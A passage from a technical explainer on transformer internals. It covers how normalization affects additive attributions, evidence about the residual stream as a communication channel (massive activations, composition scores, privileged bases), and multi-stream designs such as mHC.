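MLP layers break paths in a similar way. Suppose a neuron replaces negative values with zero, and two earlier components contribute 2 and −3 to its input. The sum is −1, so the neuron outputs 0. If we apply the function to each contribution separately, we get 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The algebra therefore doesn't determine how to divide the neuron's output between the components. We can still list what contributes to each neuron's input and what its output is added to, but we have to treat the neuron as the start of a new path.

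### How normalization ties components together

Although component outputs simply add in the stream, normalization makes the value a layer reads from one component depend on what the others wrote. Suppose component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (0, 4), so the stream contains (3, 4). The next layer applies RMSNorm with a learned scale of 1. The root mean square of the entries is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). The layer therefore reads A's entry as 0.85 instead of 3.

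If B is removed, the stream contains (3, 0). Its root mean square is √(9/2) = 2.12, and dividing by this makes the first entry 1.41. A still writes the same value, and B never wrote to that entry, but the next layer receives a value two thirds larger than before. The residual stream drawing gives a reader no reason to expect this, because it shows A and B on separate branches that meet only at plus signs.

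A common remedy is to record the divisor from an ordinary run and reuse it. With the divisor held at 3.54, A's entry stays at 0.85 whether or not B is present, and the normalized vector is again a sum of separate contributions. As with fixed attention weights, this matches the network exactly on the original run, but may not once someone changes the input or a component's output.

The error can matter even in a real network, where each component is one of many, because the divisor applies to everything in the stream. If a stream contained a hundred equally large contributions at right angles to one another, removing one would lower the divisor by only about 0.5%. But if a head adds 0.1 to a logit of 20, and removing it lowers the final divisor by 0.5%, the remaining 19.9 rises to almost exactly 20. Removing the head therefore barely changes the logit, although the calculation with the recorded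 divisor gives the head's effect as 0.1.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this error in GPT-2 small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). Using 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens, they compared each attention head's direct logit attribution with its true direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. Direct logit attribution, a popular method, scales the head's output with the recorded divisor and then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. They found the true direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. The two differed on average by 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

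That is a large error for a simplification that most diagrams don't mention. The error applies to individual heads and their direct effects, so it doesn't mean every conclusion based on the method is half wrong. A head with a very large contribution will probably still stand out.

### Folding normalization into the weights

Researchers can move most of what a normalization layer does into the neighbouring matrices without changing the output, so those operations don't interfere with the algebra.

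If LayerNorm's learned scale is (2, 0.5) and the next layer multiplies the entries by (1, 4), we can drop the scale and use the weights (2, 2) instead. The offset multiplied by the original weights is a constant, so we can add it to the next layer's bias. Subtracting the mean is also linear, since it multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix that removes the direction in which all entries are equal.

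The remaining step is the division, which no fixed matrix can replace because the divisor differs from token to token. Once the mean is removed, the standard deviation equals the root mean square, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm leave the same kind of division. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a variable reweighting of all the paths that go through that normalization. They note that paths through different layers have different divisors, which makes their importance hard to compare.

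A normalization step can be removed entirely in two cases. First, if the stream starts as the token embedding alone, the first attention layer always normalizes one of a fixed list of vectors, so one can normalize the embedding matrix in advance. Second, batch normalization, a method common in image networks, uses fixed averages once training has finished, so it can be folded into the weights. Language models rarely use batch normalization, partly because it performs worse in them.

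A drawing with no normalization boxes could therefore mean two things. The author may have folded every part of normalization except the division into the weights, which is exact, and then held the division fixed. Or the author may have left normalization out.

### Where normalization sits

So far, normalization has come at the start of each layer, an arrangement known as pre-norm. The figure in *Attention Is All You Need* shows post-norm, where it comes after the addition:

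post-norm: x_i = LayerNorm(x_{i−1} + f_i(x_{i−1}))

pre-norm: x_i = x_{i−1} + f_i(LayerNorm(x_{i−1}))

Here f_i no longer includes the normalization. A pre-norm network also normalizes once more before the unembedding.

These two are different networks, and no redrawing turns one into the other. We can see what happens to the sum by unrolling two post-norm layers, with s_1 and s_2 as the two divisors and the foldable steps left out:

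x_2 = x_0/(s_1 s_2) + f_1/(s_1 s_2) + f_2/s_2

This is still a sum of contributions, but each normalization rescales all the contributions before it by an amount that depends on the input. A drawing of an unbroken line with plus signs doesn't show this rescaling.

The field switched from post-norm to pre-norm mostly because pre-norm transformers are easier to train. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that, in a simplified transformer at the start of training, post-norm produces large gradients near the output. Gradients determine how much each training step changes the weights, so large ones make training unstable. The usual remedy is warm-up, which starts with tiny steps and gradually enlarges them. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm transformer scored about 34 with warm-up and only 8.45 without it on BLEU,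 a measure of similarity to human translations. The paper's pre-norm transformers trained well without warm-up.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard. Its weakness is that nothing on the main path limits the size of the vectors, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that they can grow exponentially from layer to layer. That paper also covers Peri-LN, a recently adopted variant that normalizes each layer's output as well as its input. The main path of a Peri-LN network still contains only additions, so the sum over layers is exact. Within an attention layer, however, all the heads share the divisor applied to their combined output, so drawing them as separate again requires holding that divisor fixed.

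### Does the 2017 figure match its own code?

According to a popular account in the newsletter article *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*, the famous figure shows post-norm but the official code defaults to pre-norm. A reader disputed this in the comments after finding the default "dan" in the official repository. It stands for dropout (switching off random values during training), add, normalize, which is the order in the figure.

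The disagreement is partly about which code counts as official. The newsletter article specifies the "updated" code. According to the author notes in the 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues, tensor2tensor, a Google software library, replaced an earlier codebase during the project. *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation*, a later paper by many of the same people, says the library contains the transformer's reference implementation.

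The library also supports more than one order. Blaze_블즈 (2023), in *NLP 트랜스포머 코드 스터디 리뷰 (2) transformer.py*, reproduces much of its transformer file. The code calls one function before each layer and another after it, and the settings determine which of them normalizes. According to a comment in the file, pre-norm needs an extra normalization at the end because the output is the sum of many unnormalized layer outputs and can grow very large.

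Other developers treated the paper and the later code as different. According to a note in Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.modules.transformer_layer*, the original paper normalizes last, whereas the tensor2tensor code includes a suggestion that learning is more robust with normalization first. A forum question, *where should we place layer normalization in a transformer model*, quotes a separate Google implementation that normalizes first. *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) lists the 2017 paper under post-norm and the 2018 library under pre-norm.

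The figure matches the text of the 2017 paper, which gives the output of each layer as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), and the reader's "dan" setting matches both. So the figure probably showed the published model correctly, and the recommended settings changed afterwards. None of these sources records the settings of the original training runs, so this is unconfirmed. Either way, anyone using the 2017 figure as a guide to a current model will usually put normalization in the wrong place.

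### Taking normalization out of trained networks

To test whether a network could do without the division, Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced each token's standard deviation in GPT-2 small with one constant, the average over a few prompts. Doing this everywhere at once broke the network beyond repair. The replacement is a much harsher change than reusing the divisors recorded on a given text, because it uses the same number for every token in every text.

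Heimersheim succeeded by removing the normalization layers one at a time and training the network a little after each removal so that the remaining weights could adjust. The first token of a text and the markers between texts needed a separate constant until near the end of the procedure, because their standard deviations tend to be much larger. It took about two hours on one graphics processor.

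The best version had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 small that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm. Loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. On a second, more varied collection of text, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimated that this was like shrinking the network from 117 million parameters to 93 million, a drop in performance that no company would accept in a commercial model.

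Baroni and colleagues, with Heimersheim among them, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that discouraged the standard deviation from varying between tokens. Their losses on web text, after equal amounts of extra training, were:

| GPT-2 size | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
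| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

A loss increase of 0.025 means that the probability given to the correct token is typically about 2.5% lower. Longer training didn't close the gap. The increase also depends on the text. On the more varied collection, the XL network without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences, but its median loss was close to normal. After the researchers filtered out sequences with tokens that didn't occur in the web text, such as control characters, the loss was again 0.025 higher than with LayerNorm.

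The more recent *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually removes the normalization inside GPT-2 during extra training. With only the final LayerNorm kept, the losses at all four model sizes were in the same range as those of Baroni and colleagues' networks.

These experiments show that a network very like GPT-2 can work without the division, but there is good evidence that the original GPT-2 uses it. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but change all the logits by nearly the same amount. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a reader who assumed these neurons only add to the stream would think they did nothing.

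These neurons work through the divisor instead. A large addition to the stream raises the divisor, which shrinks all the logits and makes the prediction less certain. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the value of each of three such neurons with its average, the original network's loss rose. The same change had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also more confident than the original, and its confidence was less often justified, though the researchers suspect that the neurons' lost effect is only part of the reason.

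Removing normalization made direct logit attribution exact, as the algebra implies. But on 480 prompts like the "Mary" example, it didn't improve the accuracy of attribution patching in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching is a faster method that uses gradients to estimate what patching would do. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of its error, but this result suggests that most of the error comes from the network's other nonlinear steps, the attention softmax and the MLP neurons.

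## Does the residual stream behave like a shared channel?

Transformer diagrams show the residual stream as one shared line through which heads and MLP layers exchange information. Elhage and colleagues described the stream as a communication channel, which combines five claims: the stream does no processing of its own, information stays in it until a layer deletes it, each component reads from and writes to its own subspaces, capacity is scarce, and no direction in the stream is special.

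The evidence for these claims is uneven. In a pre-norm network, the claim about processing follows from the architecture. Experiments support the claims about persistence and separate subspaces, with some limits. The claim about scarcity still rests mostly on a counting argument. The claim about directions is an exact identity when applied to what a network can compute, but trained networks have special directions.

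### From a way of thinking to a stated fact

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they "generally think of" the residual stream as a communication channel. Surveys from 2026 tend to omit that qualification. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the stream the "fundamental communication channel" between layers and says that it "preserves a shared memory state". Barez and colleagues write that it "serves as the shared communication channel". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) states as background that every component reads from the stream and writes an update back into it.

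The statement by Liang and colleagues is the safest of these. It is true of a pre-norm network in the sense in which papers use "reading" and "writing". "Memory" and "communication" also imply that what a component adds is still there many layers later and that some later component uses it. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for editing the facts a model has learned, is more cautious. It says that the field "has coalesced around a particular interpretation of the Transformer architecture" and describes the residual stream as part of that interpretation.

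### Does the stream do any processing?

In a pre-norm network, only additions happen on the main path before the final normalization, so the stream does no processing. But adding a vector to the stream at one layer does not, in general, change the stream at later layers by that vector or by some simple function of it, because what the later layers add depends on the input they receive. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* examines the common mistake of inferring otherwise from the fact that the stream is a sum.

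The note adds that a network without residual connections fits the same formula. Its current state is also a linear combination of layer outputs, with a weight of one on the latest output and zero on all earlier ones. So linearity in this weak sense can't be what makes transformers easier to analyse than other networks.

In an ordinary pre-norm network, normalization comes before the neurons, so an MLP layer's contribution is exactly a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors. The note claims that it isn't, because normalization comes after the neurons, but that is true of designs that normalize each layer's output, not of pre-norm networks.

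The main objection matters because popular methods rely on additivity. Steering adds a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour, and the logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the stream partway through the network to see which token scores highest there. Both can give useful results. The note suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that preserve additive changes, but it argues that researchers should judge each method by its results and not by the architecture. That seems right, since either method could fail on the same architecture with different weights.

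### Does information persist until a layer deletes it?

If layers can only add to the stream, a contribution stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative. Suppose the stream contains (3, 5), and a neuron reads the first entry and writes its negative back to that entry. The neuron adds (−3, 0), which leaves (0, 5).

Elhage and colleagues saw signs of this in trained weights. Some neurons had output weights that pointed almost exactly opposite to their input weights. Some heads attended mainly to the current token and had a W_OV matrix with large negative eigenvalues, so they read certain directions and wrote them back with the sign reversed. The researchers described this as possible "memory management", but warned that such components might delete information only in some situations.

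Better evidence comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reports that a very few entries of the stream are far larger than the rest, sometimes by a factor of 100,000. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in two fixed dimensions out of thousands, at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay nearly the same regardless of the input.

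Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tracked massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. Counted with attention and MLP layers separate, Llama 2 7B has 64 layers and Qwen3 8B has 72. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear at layer 4 and stay until layer 62, which cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, they appear at layer 14, and layers 70 and 72 cancel them. The layers in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same entries. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer rather than gradually.

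The channel picture predicts this pattern, in which one layer writes a value, the value persists through dozens of other layers, and a late layer deletes it. But the value hardly depends on the text, so it carries almost no information about it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compare massive activations to extra parameters of the model. Massive activations show that the stream can hold a value for most of the network's depth, but not that ordinary information about a word lasts as long.

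A component's output can also stay in the sum without remaining readable. Each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, so one huge entry shrinks all the others. If a stream has 4,096 entries, one equal to 2,000 and the rest equal to 1, its root mean square is about 31. The next layer then receives about 64 for the large entry and 0.03 for each of the others. Without the large entry, it would have received 1 for each.

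Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed this effect in Llama 2 7B. The vectors at the affected positions differ from one another before the massive activations appear, but afterwards they point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities approaching 1. The stream's other contents at those positions remain in the sum, but most of them hardly reach the layers in between.

A milder version could affect every position, since the vectors in a pre-norm stream can grow from layer to layer. If they grew by 5% per layer, they would be seven times as long after 40 layers, and an early contribution would reach a layer at that depth at a seventh of its original strength. A layer can therefore weaken earlier information just by adding to the stream, even if it deletes nothing.

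### Why do massive activations exist?

Massive activations seem to support attention sinks, in which many heads put most of their attention on the first token when there is nothing useful to attend to. The nearly constant vector at that position gives those heads a reliable target.

Some networks can do without massive activations, though a network that has learned to use them may well need them. This narrows an earlier claim by Sun, Chen and colleagues, who called massive activations "indispensable". Sun, Canziani and colleagues later trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. With standard pre-norm, the largest activation reached 3,818. Three other normalization schemes brought it down to between 92 and 520, but the attention sinks remained. The change did not make perplexity worse. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model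 is about the next token, was 10.1 for the standard model and 9.8 to 10.0 for the others.

The exact cause is still in dispute. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the sudden jump to an MLP layer that in effect squares part of its input. This explanation requires the layer's activation function to pass its input through almost unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this condition holds for only a few models, and proposes instead that a single entry of the MLP layer's input controls whether massive activations appear.

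### Do components use subspaces of their own?

Because each head can write to only a small share of the stream's directions, Elhage and colleagues argued that heads could easily use separate subspaces and not affect each other, or use overlapping ones to pass information on. To measure the overlap, they used a composition score. If W is the matrix with which one component writes and R is the matrix with which a later one reads, the score is

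C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. For the neurons in the virtual weights example, which write (2, 1) and read (1, 1), it is 3 / (√5 · √2), or about 0.95.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested the score on heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had linked. In the "Mary" task, a few "inhibition heads" make a later head attend less to the repeated name, John, so that it copies Mary instead. Heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than randomly chosen ones.

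They then split each head's W_OV into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and the connection now stood out. In one inhibition head, one part's score with the later head was five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's parts. Setting the best-matched part of one inhibition head to zero usually weakened the later head's preference for Mary by 7% to 14%, although it had little effect for one of the four inhibition heads.

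A stronger test replaced an inhibition head's output with a chosen amount of that one direction. The amount determined which name the later head avoided. A large amount suppressed the name in one position and a small amount suppressed the name in the other, whichever names they were. The channel thus carried something like "ignore the first name" rather than "ignore John". Patching the inhibition channels between pairs of similar prompts reduced the model's preference for its original answer by 97.5%, but the answer switched only 35% of the time. The channel therefore matters a great deal, but other parts of the network probably affect the choice too.

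Merullo and colleagues found narrow channels, one or two dimensions wide, through which one head affects a later head's queries or values. They found none through which a head affects a later head's keys, which is how induction heads locate the token to copy. The claim that heads communicate through a few dimensions is therefore too general, even for this one small model.

### A map of the whole network

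Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated the composition score for every pair of components in seven networks with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each score with the one expected if the two components' directions were randomly oriented. In an untrained network, 2% to 3% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above the expected score, and a similar share scored more than two below it. In the trained networks, 70% to 89% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above or below it.

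Many pairs of heads overlapped less than expected by chance. For the route into a later head's keys in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs were well above chance and 34% were well below. For the route into its values, 65% were well below. Wang also tracked two of the networks, Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8B, through training and found that below-chance overlap appeared only after the strong connections had formed. These figures support the 2021 argument that heads can operate without interfering with each other, and suggest that training actively reduces their overlap. Wang leaves open why below-chance overlap is most common for values.

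If nearly half of all pairs are connected more strongly than chance, that test isn't enough to identify the important connections. Wang therefore also compared each pair with others of the same type and the same distance apart in the network. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small. An algorithm used these to sort the heads into five groups, one of which had 30 heads, including all five induction heads.

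To test whether the group mattered, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again, and measured how much better it predicted the second half. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with averages removed 94.7% of that improvement. Doing the same to random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically removed 1.9%, and ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. Wang had therefore used the weights to find heads that help predict repeated tokens but that the usual test for induction heads missed.

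This is strong evidence for one group, which Wang chose because its function was already known. The map is also based on what the weights make possible, so two heads can have a high score and still pass on little if the first rarely writes anything when the model processes the texts people actually give it.

### Is capacity scarce?

Elhage and colleagues expected "residual stream bandwidth" to be in high demand. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, and together they have 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The same number of neurons will read from it in later layers. But they also found that in large models the token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other information.

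The ratio of 100 to 1 is possible because a stream with 1,000 dimensions can carry more than 1,000 separate messages. Only 1,000 directions can be at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more can be nearly at right angles. Using such directions to represent more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because a component that reads one direction also picks up a little from the others.

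We can estimate how much features interfere when they share the stream. In a stream with d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions averages 1/d. If n other features of equal strength are active, their combined interference is typically about √(n/d) times the strength of the feature a component is reading. With 1,000 dimensions and 10 other active features, that is 0.1. With 1,000 other active features it is 1, which would be too much interference to read the feature reliably. The number of features active at the same time therefore matters more than the total number of neurons, which is what the 2021 estimate counts.

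It also treats every earlier neuron as a possible sender to every later one. In GPT-2 small, Wang counted 140,927 neuron pairs whose write and read directions had a cosine of at least 0.2 (ignoring sign), compared with about 14 expected by chance. That is still only about one pair in 4,400, so most neurons have no strong connection to most others. Weaker connections could add up, though, so the count doesn't show that the stream has spare capacity.

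Merullo and colleagues found a channel that seems to fill up. They gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then the same list with one missing, and the model had to name the missing object. Its inhibition heads indicate a position in the list using a three-dimensional subspace, in which each position has its own region. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented.

Manually setting the stream to the right region raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four. This required knowing the position of the correct answer, so it shows what the subspace can represent but isn't a practical fix. The limit applies to only three of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the stream as a whole may have plenty of room even though GPT-2 small fails at long lists.

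Elhage and colleagues suggested that layers delete information to free up space. The removal of massive activations is weak evidence for this because it has a simpler explanation. If they were still there at the end, the final normalization would shrink everything else before the unembedding. The idea that space is scarce is plausible but less well tested than the other claims.

### The rotation argument

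The last claim is that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that its individual entries have no special significance. The argument is short. Let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with RW, and every matrix M that reads from it with MRᵀ. The stream now contains Rx instead of x, but each layer still receives

(MRᵀ)(Rx) = Mx

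so it computes the same thing and writes a rotated version of its old output. The embedding counts as a writer and the unembedding as a reader, so the logits stay the same as well.

RMSNorm preserves this rotation symmetry once its learned scale is folded into the next matrix, because it then only divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation leaves unchanged. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, states the identity for modern transformers and notes that the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding must share the same rotation R. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

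If training were equally likely to produce any of these equivalent networks, we would expect each feature to lie in a random direction. In a stream with 1,280 entries, a feature would typically contribute about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its size to each entry, and no entry should be consistently larger than the others.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model and found that, in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 entries of the residual stream sometimes took extreme values, defined as above 6 or below −6. The paper also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained model, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

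### Why are some entries special?

The researchers first suspected that LayerNorm caused the extreme values, so they trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that treats all coordinates alike, but the extreme values remained. When they then rotated the trained model's weights as described in the argument, its loss hardly changed. The identity therefore holds in practice, even with rounding errors, although the model still has special coordinates.

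They also trained models that rotated vectors on their way into and out of the stream. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, but the special entries disappeared from the stream. The extreme values reappeared in the coordinates used inside the layers when all layers shared one rotation, but almost vanished when each layer had a different one. The special entries thus seem to be a side effect of training all the layers in the same coordinates, and the model doesn't seem to need them.

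Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected Adam, the usual algorithm for updating the weights during training. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (2, 1). Adam's first step is in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (2.24, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is the gradient's direction. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases.

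Later work supports this suspicion. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a 12-million-parameter model that developed special entries when trained with Adam, but not when trained with stochastic gradient descent. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect in a matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while gradient descent gave the same solution up to rounding error. No choice of coordinates was better for Adam on average. The first test used a tiny language model, so we can't be sure that Adam is the only cause in large ones. Adam could explain why large values fall on single entries, while the normalization experiments help explain why some of those values become enormous.

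The rotation argument shows that no entry of the residual stream has to be special, because any network has equivalent rotated versions. It doesn't determine which version training will produce, and in networks trained in the usual way, some entries are special.

It also doesn't say that all directions matter equally. A rotation moves an important direction somewhere else but leaves it just as important. Wang found two such directions in each of six networks by looking for those that the heads, the embedding and the unembedding used most, and then choosing the two most closely tied to token position. Deleting them from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding had drastic effects:

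| Network | Copying of repeated tokens lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Rise after deleting two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 0.0 |

Wang calls this subspace "induction-critical", but judging by the third column, it appears to be critical for much more than induction. A rise of 1.6 means the probability of the correct next token typically falls to a fifth. Pythia-6.9B's rise of 8.6 means the probability typically falls by a factor of more than 5,000, so the model can hardly predict text at all. Wang left a seventh network, GPT-Neo-125M, out of the comparison because deleting even two random directions removed 60% to 98% of its copying.

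### What has the channel picture predicted?

The best defence of the channel picture is that researchers have used it to make correct predictions. According to the 2021 account of induction heads, an earlier head must write information about the previous token where the induction head's keys can read it. In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, which used no information about what any head does, the same previous-token head had the strongest connection to the keys of all five induction heads. Merullo and colleagues recovered almost the whole "Mary" circuit from the weights, without running the model, although they started from heads that others had already identified.

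The shared-channel picture also implies that distant layers can be connected as directly as neighbouring ones. The connections Wang selected in GPT-2 small spanned a median of five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs. A reader of the stacked drawing would have expected mostly short connections.

The prediction about special entries was useful although it was wrong. Without the rotation argument, a few large values would have looked like an ordinary quirk of a trained network. Because the argument implied they shouldn't be there, researchers looked for a cause and found evidence that the Adam optimizer produces them.

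Most of these successes came from multiplying the weights of pairs of components rather than studying the contents of the stream. Elhage and colleagues recommended this approach in 2021. They expected the stream's contents to be unusually hard to interpret, because so many components share so few dimensions, and concluded that the stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". The stream is only the sum of what the heads and neurons write, so they preferred to trace how each of those contributions affects later components and the logits.

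## Which transformers have a single residual stream?

Most published language models have a single residual stream. GPT-2, Llama 2 and OLMo 2, for example, keep one vector per token position and add each layer's output to it. But some of the largest open-weight models of 2026 use other designs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps four vectors per token, and each layer in Kimi K3 takes a weighted average of earlier results instead of reading one running total. The experiments on persistence, subspaces and special entries described above all used single-stream models, so their results may not apply to these designs.

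### Parallel blocks

Some designs change the drawing without changing the number of streams. In a standard block, the MLP layer reads the stream after the attention layer has added to it. In GPT-J, a 2021 model from the research group EleutherAI, and in Google's PaLM (2022), both layers read the same state:

n = LayerNorm(x)

x_new = x + Attention(n) + MLP(n)

This lets the hardware do more of the work at once. There is still a single stream, and the only change the drawing needs is to show both branches leaving the line at the same point.

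A standard block can't be redrawn as a parallel block, however, because the two compute different things. Suppose the stream holds the number 1, the attention layer adds a copy of its input, and the MLP layer adds the square of its input. In the standard block, the stream becomes 1 + 1 = 2 after the attention layer and 2 + 4 = 6 after the MLP layer. In the parallel block, it becomes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An MLP layer in a parallel block can't use the output of the attention heads in the same block, so an arrow from one of those heads to the MLP layer makes sense in a circuit graph of GPT-2 but not in one of GPT-J.

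### Hyper-connections and mHC

Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the single vector with a multi-stream residual pathway of n vectors per token, usually four. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, added a constraint that makes the design stable in large models. The name is short for "manifold-constrained hyper-connections". Both versions update the streams like this:

X_{i+1} = H_res X_i + H_postᵀ layer(H_pre X_i)

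X_i is a table with one row per stream. The attention or MLP layer is the same size as before, and for each token it still takes in one vector and produces one. The read map H_pre has one weight per stream, and the layer's input is the weighted sum of the streams. The write map H_post also has one weight per stream, which sets how much of the layer's output that stream receives. The mixing matrix H_res has n × n weights that blend the old streams.

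Suppose two streams contain (1, 0) and (0, 2). With read weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the layer receives (0.5, 1). Suppose it outputs (2, 2). The write weights are 1 and 0.5, and the mixing matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Mixing turns the old streams into (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 1.8). Adding the layer's output, multiplied by each stream's write weight, gives (2.9, 2.2) and (1.1, 2.8).

The weights vary from token to token. To get a token's weights at each layer, the network normalizes that token's streams, multiplies them by a learned matrix and adds learned constants. All the streams start as copies of the token's embedding, and after the last layer the network combines them into one vector for the unembedding.

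mHC requires H_res to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. The matrix in the example is doubly stochastic, so although it changed both streams, their sum stayed at (1, 2). The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so mixing the streams preserves their sum across any number of layers. With a single stream, the only such matrix is the number 1, which gives the ordinary residual connection.

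Without the constraint, small changes in scale compound. If each mixing matrix enlarged the streams by 10%, they would be about 300 times as large after 60 layers. In a 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained hyper-connections, Xie and colleagues measured a combined gain of up to 3,000, and the training loss jumped at about step 12,000. With mHC, the largest gain was about 1.6. It can exceed 1 because the network enforces the constraint only approximately, by rescaling rows and columns in turn 20 times. The mHC model's final loss was 0.021 lower than an ordinary model's, and it scored 51.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with the ordinary model's 43.8. In the company's large-scale training, using four streams added 6.7% to the training time.

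### What a correct drawing of mHC would contain

A correct drawing would have n lines running up the page. They would start as copies of the embedding and merge before the unembedding. At each layer, a weighted sum of the lines would enter the layer's box. The box's output would return to every line with a separate weight, and weighted connections would also link each line to itself and to all the others. With four streams, that makes 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 weights per layer. The drawing would also have to show that the streams determine these weights. Any values printed beside the connections would apply to one token or to an average over many.

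The number of lines is partly a drawing convention, because four vectors of 4,096 entries can be placed end to end to make one vector of 16,384. If every mixing matrix were the identity, each stream would pass through unchanged, and a single wide line with plus signs would be exact, although each layer could read from it and write to it only in restricted ways. Other mixing matrices make that drawing wrong because they change the contents of the line between additions.

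Elhage and colleagues' virtual weights still apply in a modified form. The read, write and mixing weights apply to whole vectors, so an earlier layer's output reaches a later layer scaled by a single number but otherwise unchanged. In the example, the layer wrote to the two streams with weights 1 and 0.5. If the next layer has the same mixing matrix, these weights become 0.95 and 0.55. A third layer that reads both streams with weight 0.5 then receives the first layer's output at 0.75 times its original strength. In a single-stream pre-norm network that number is always 1, but in mHC it depends on the token, so the virtual weights can't be calculated from the stored matrices alone.

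### Four streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how a large trained model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, uses these options. The model has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Its 43 blocks contain 86 attention and MLP layers, each with its own read map, write map and mixing matrix.

To measure how many streams a layer uses, the researchers scaled its read or write weights to sum to 1 and divided 1 by the sum of their squares. Four equal weights give 4, a single nonzero weight gives 1, and weights of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 give about 1.7. By this measure, layers read from an average of 2.0 streams and wrote to 1.8. Most tokens in a text had the same dominant stream at a given layer, but that stream changed with depth. Stream 0 or 1 was dominant in 32 of the 44 read maps in the first 22 blocks, and stream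 2 or 3 in 36 of the 42 after that. At 38% of the layers, different streams dominated reading and writing.

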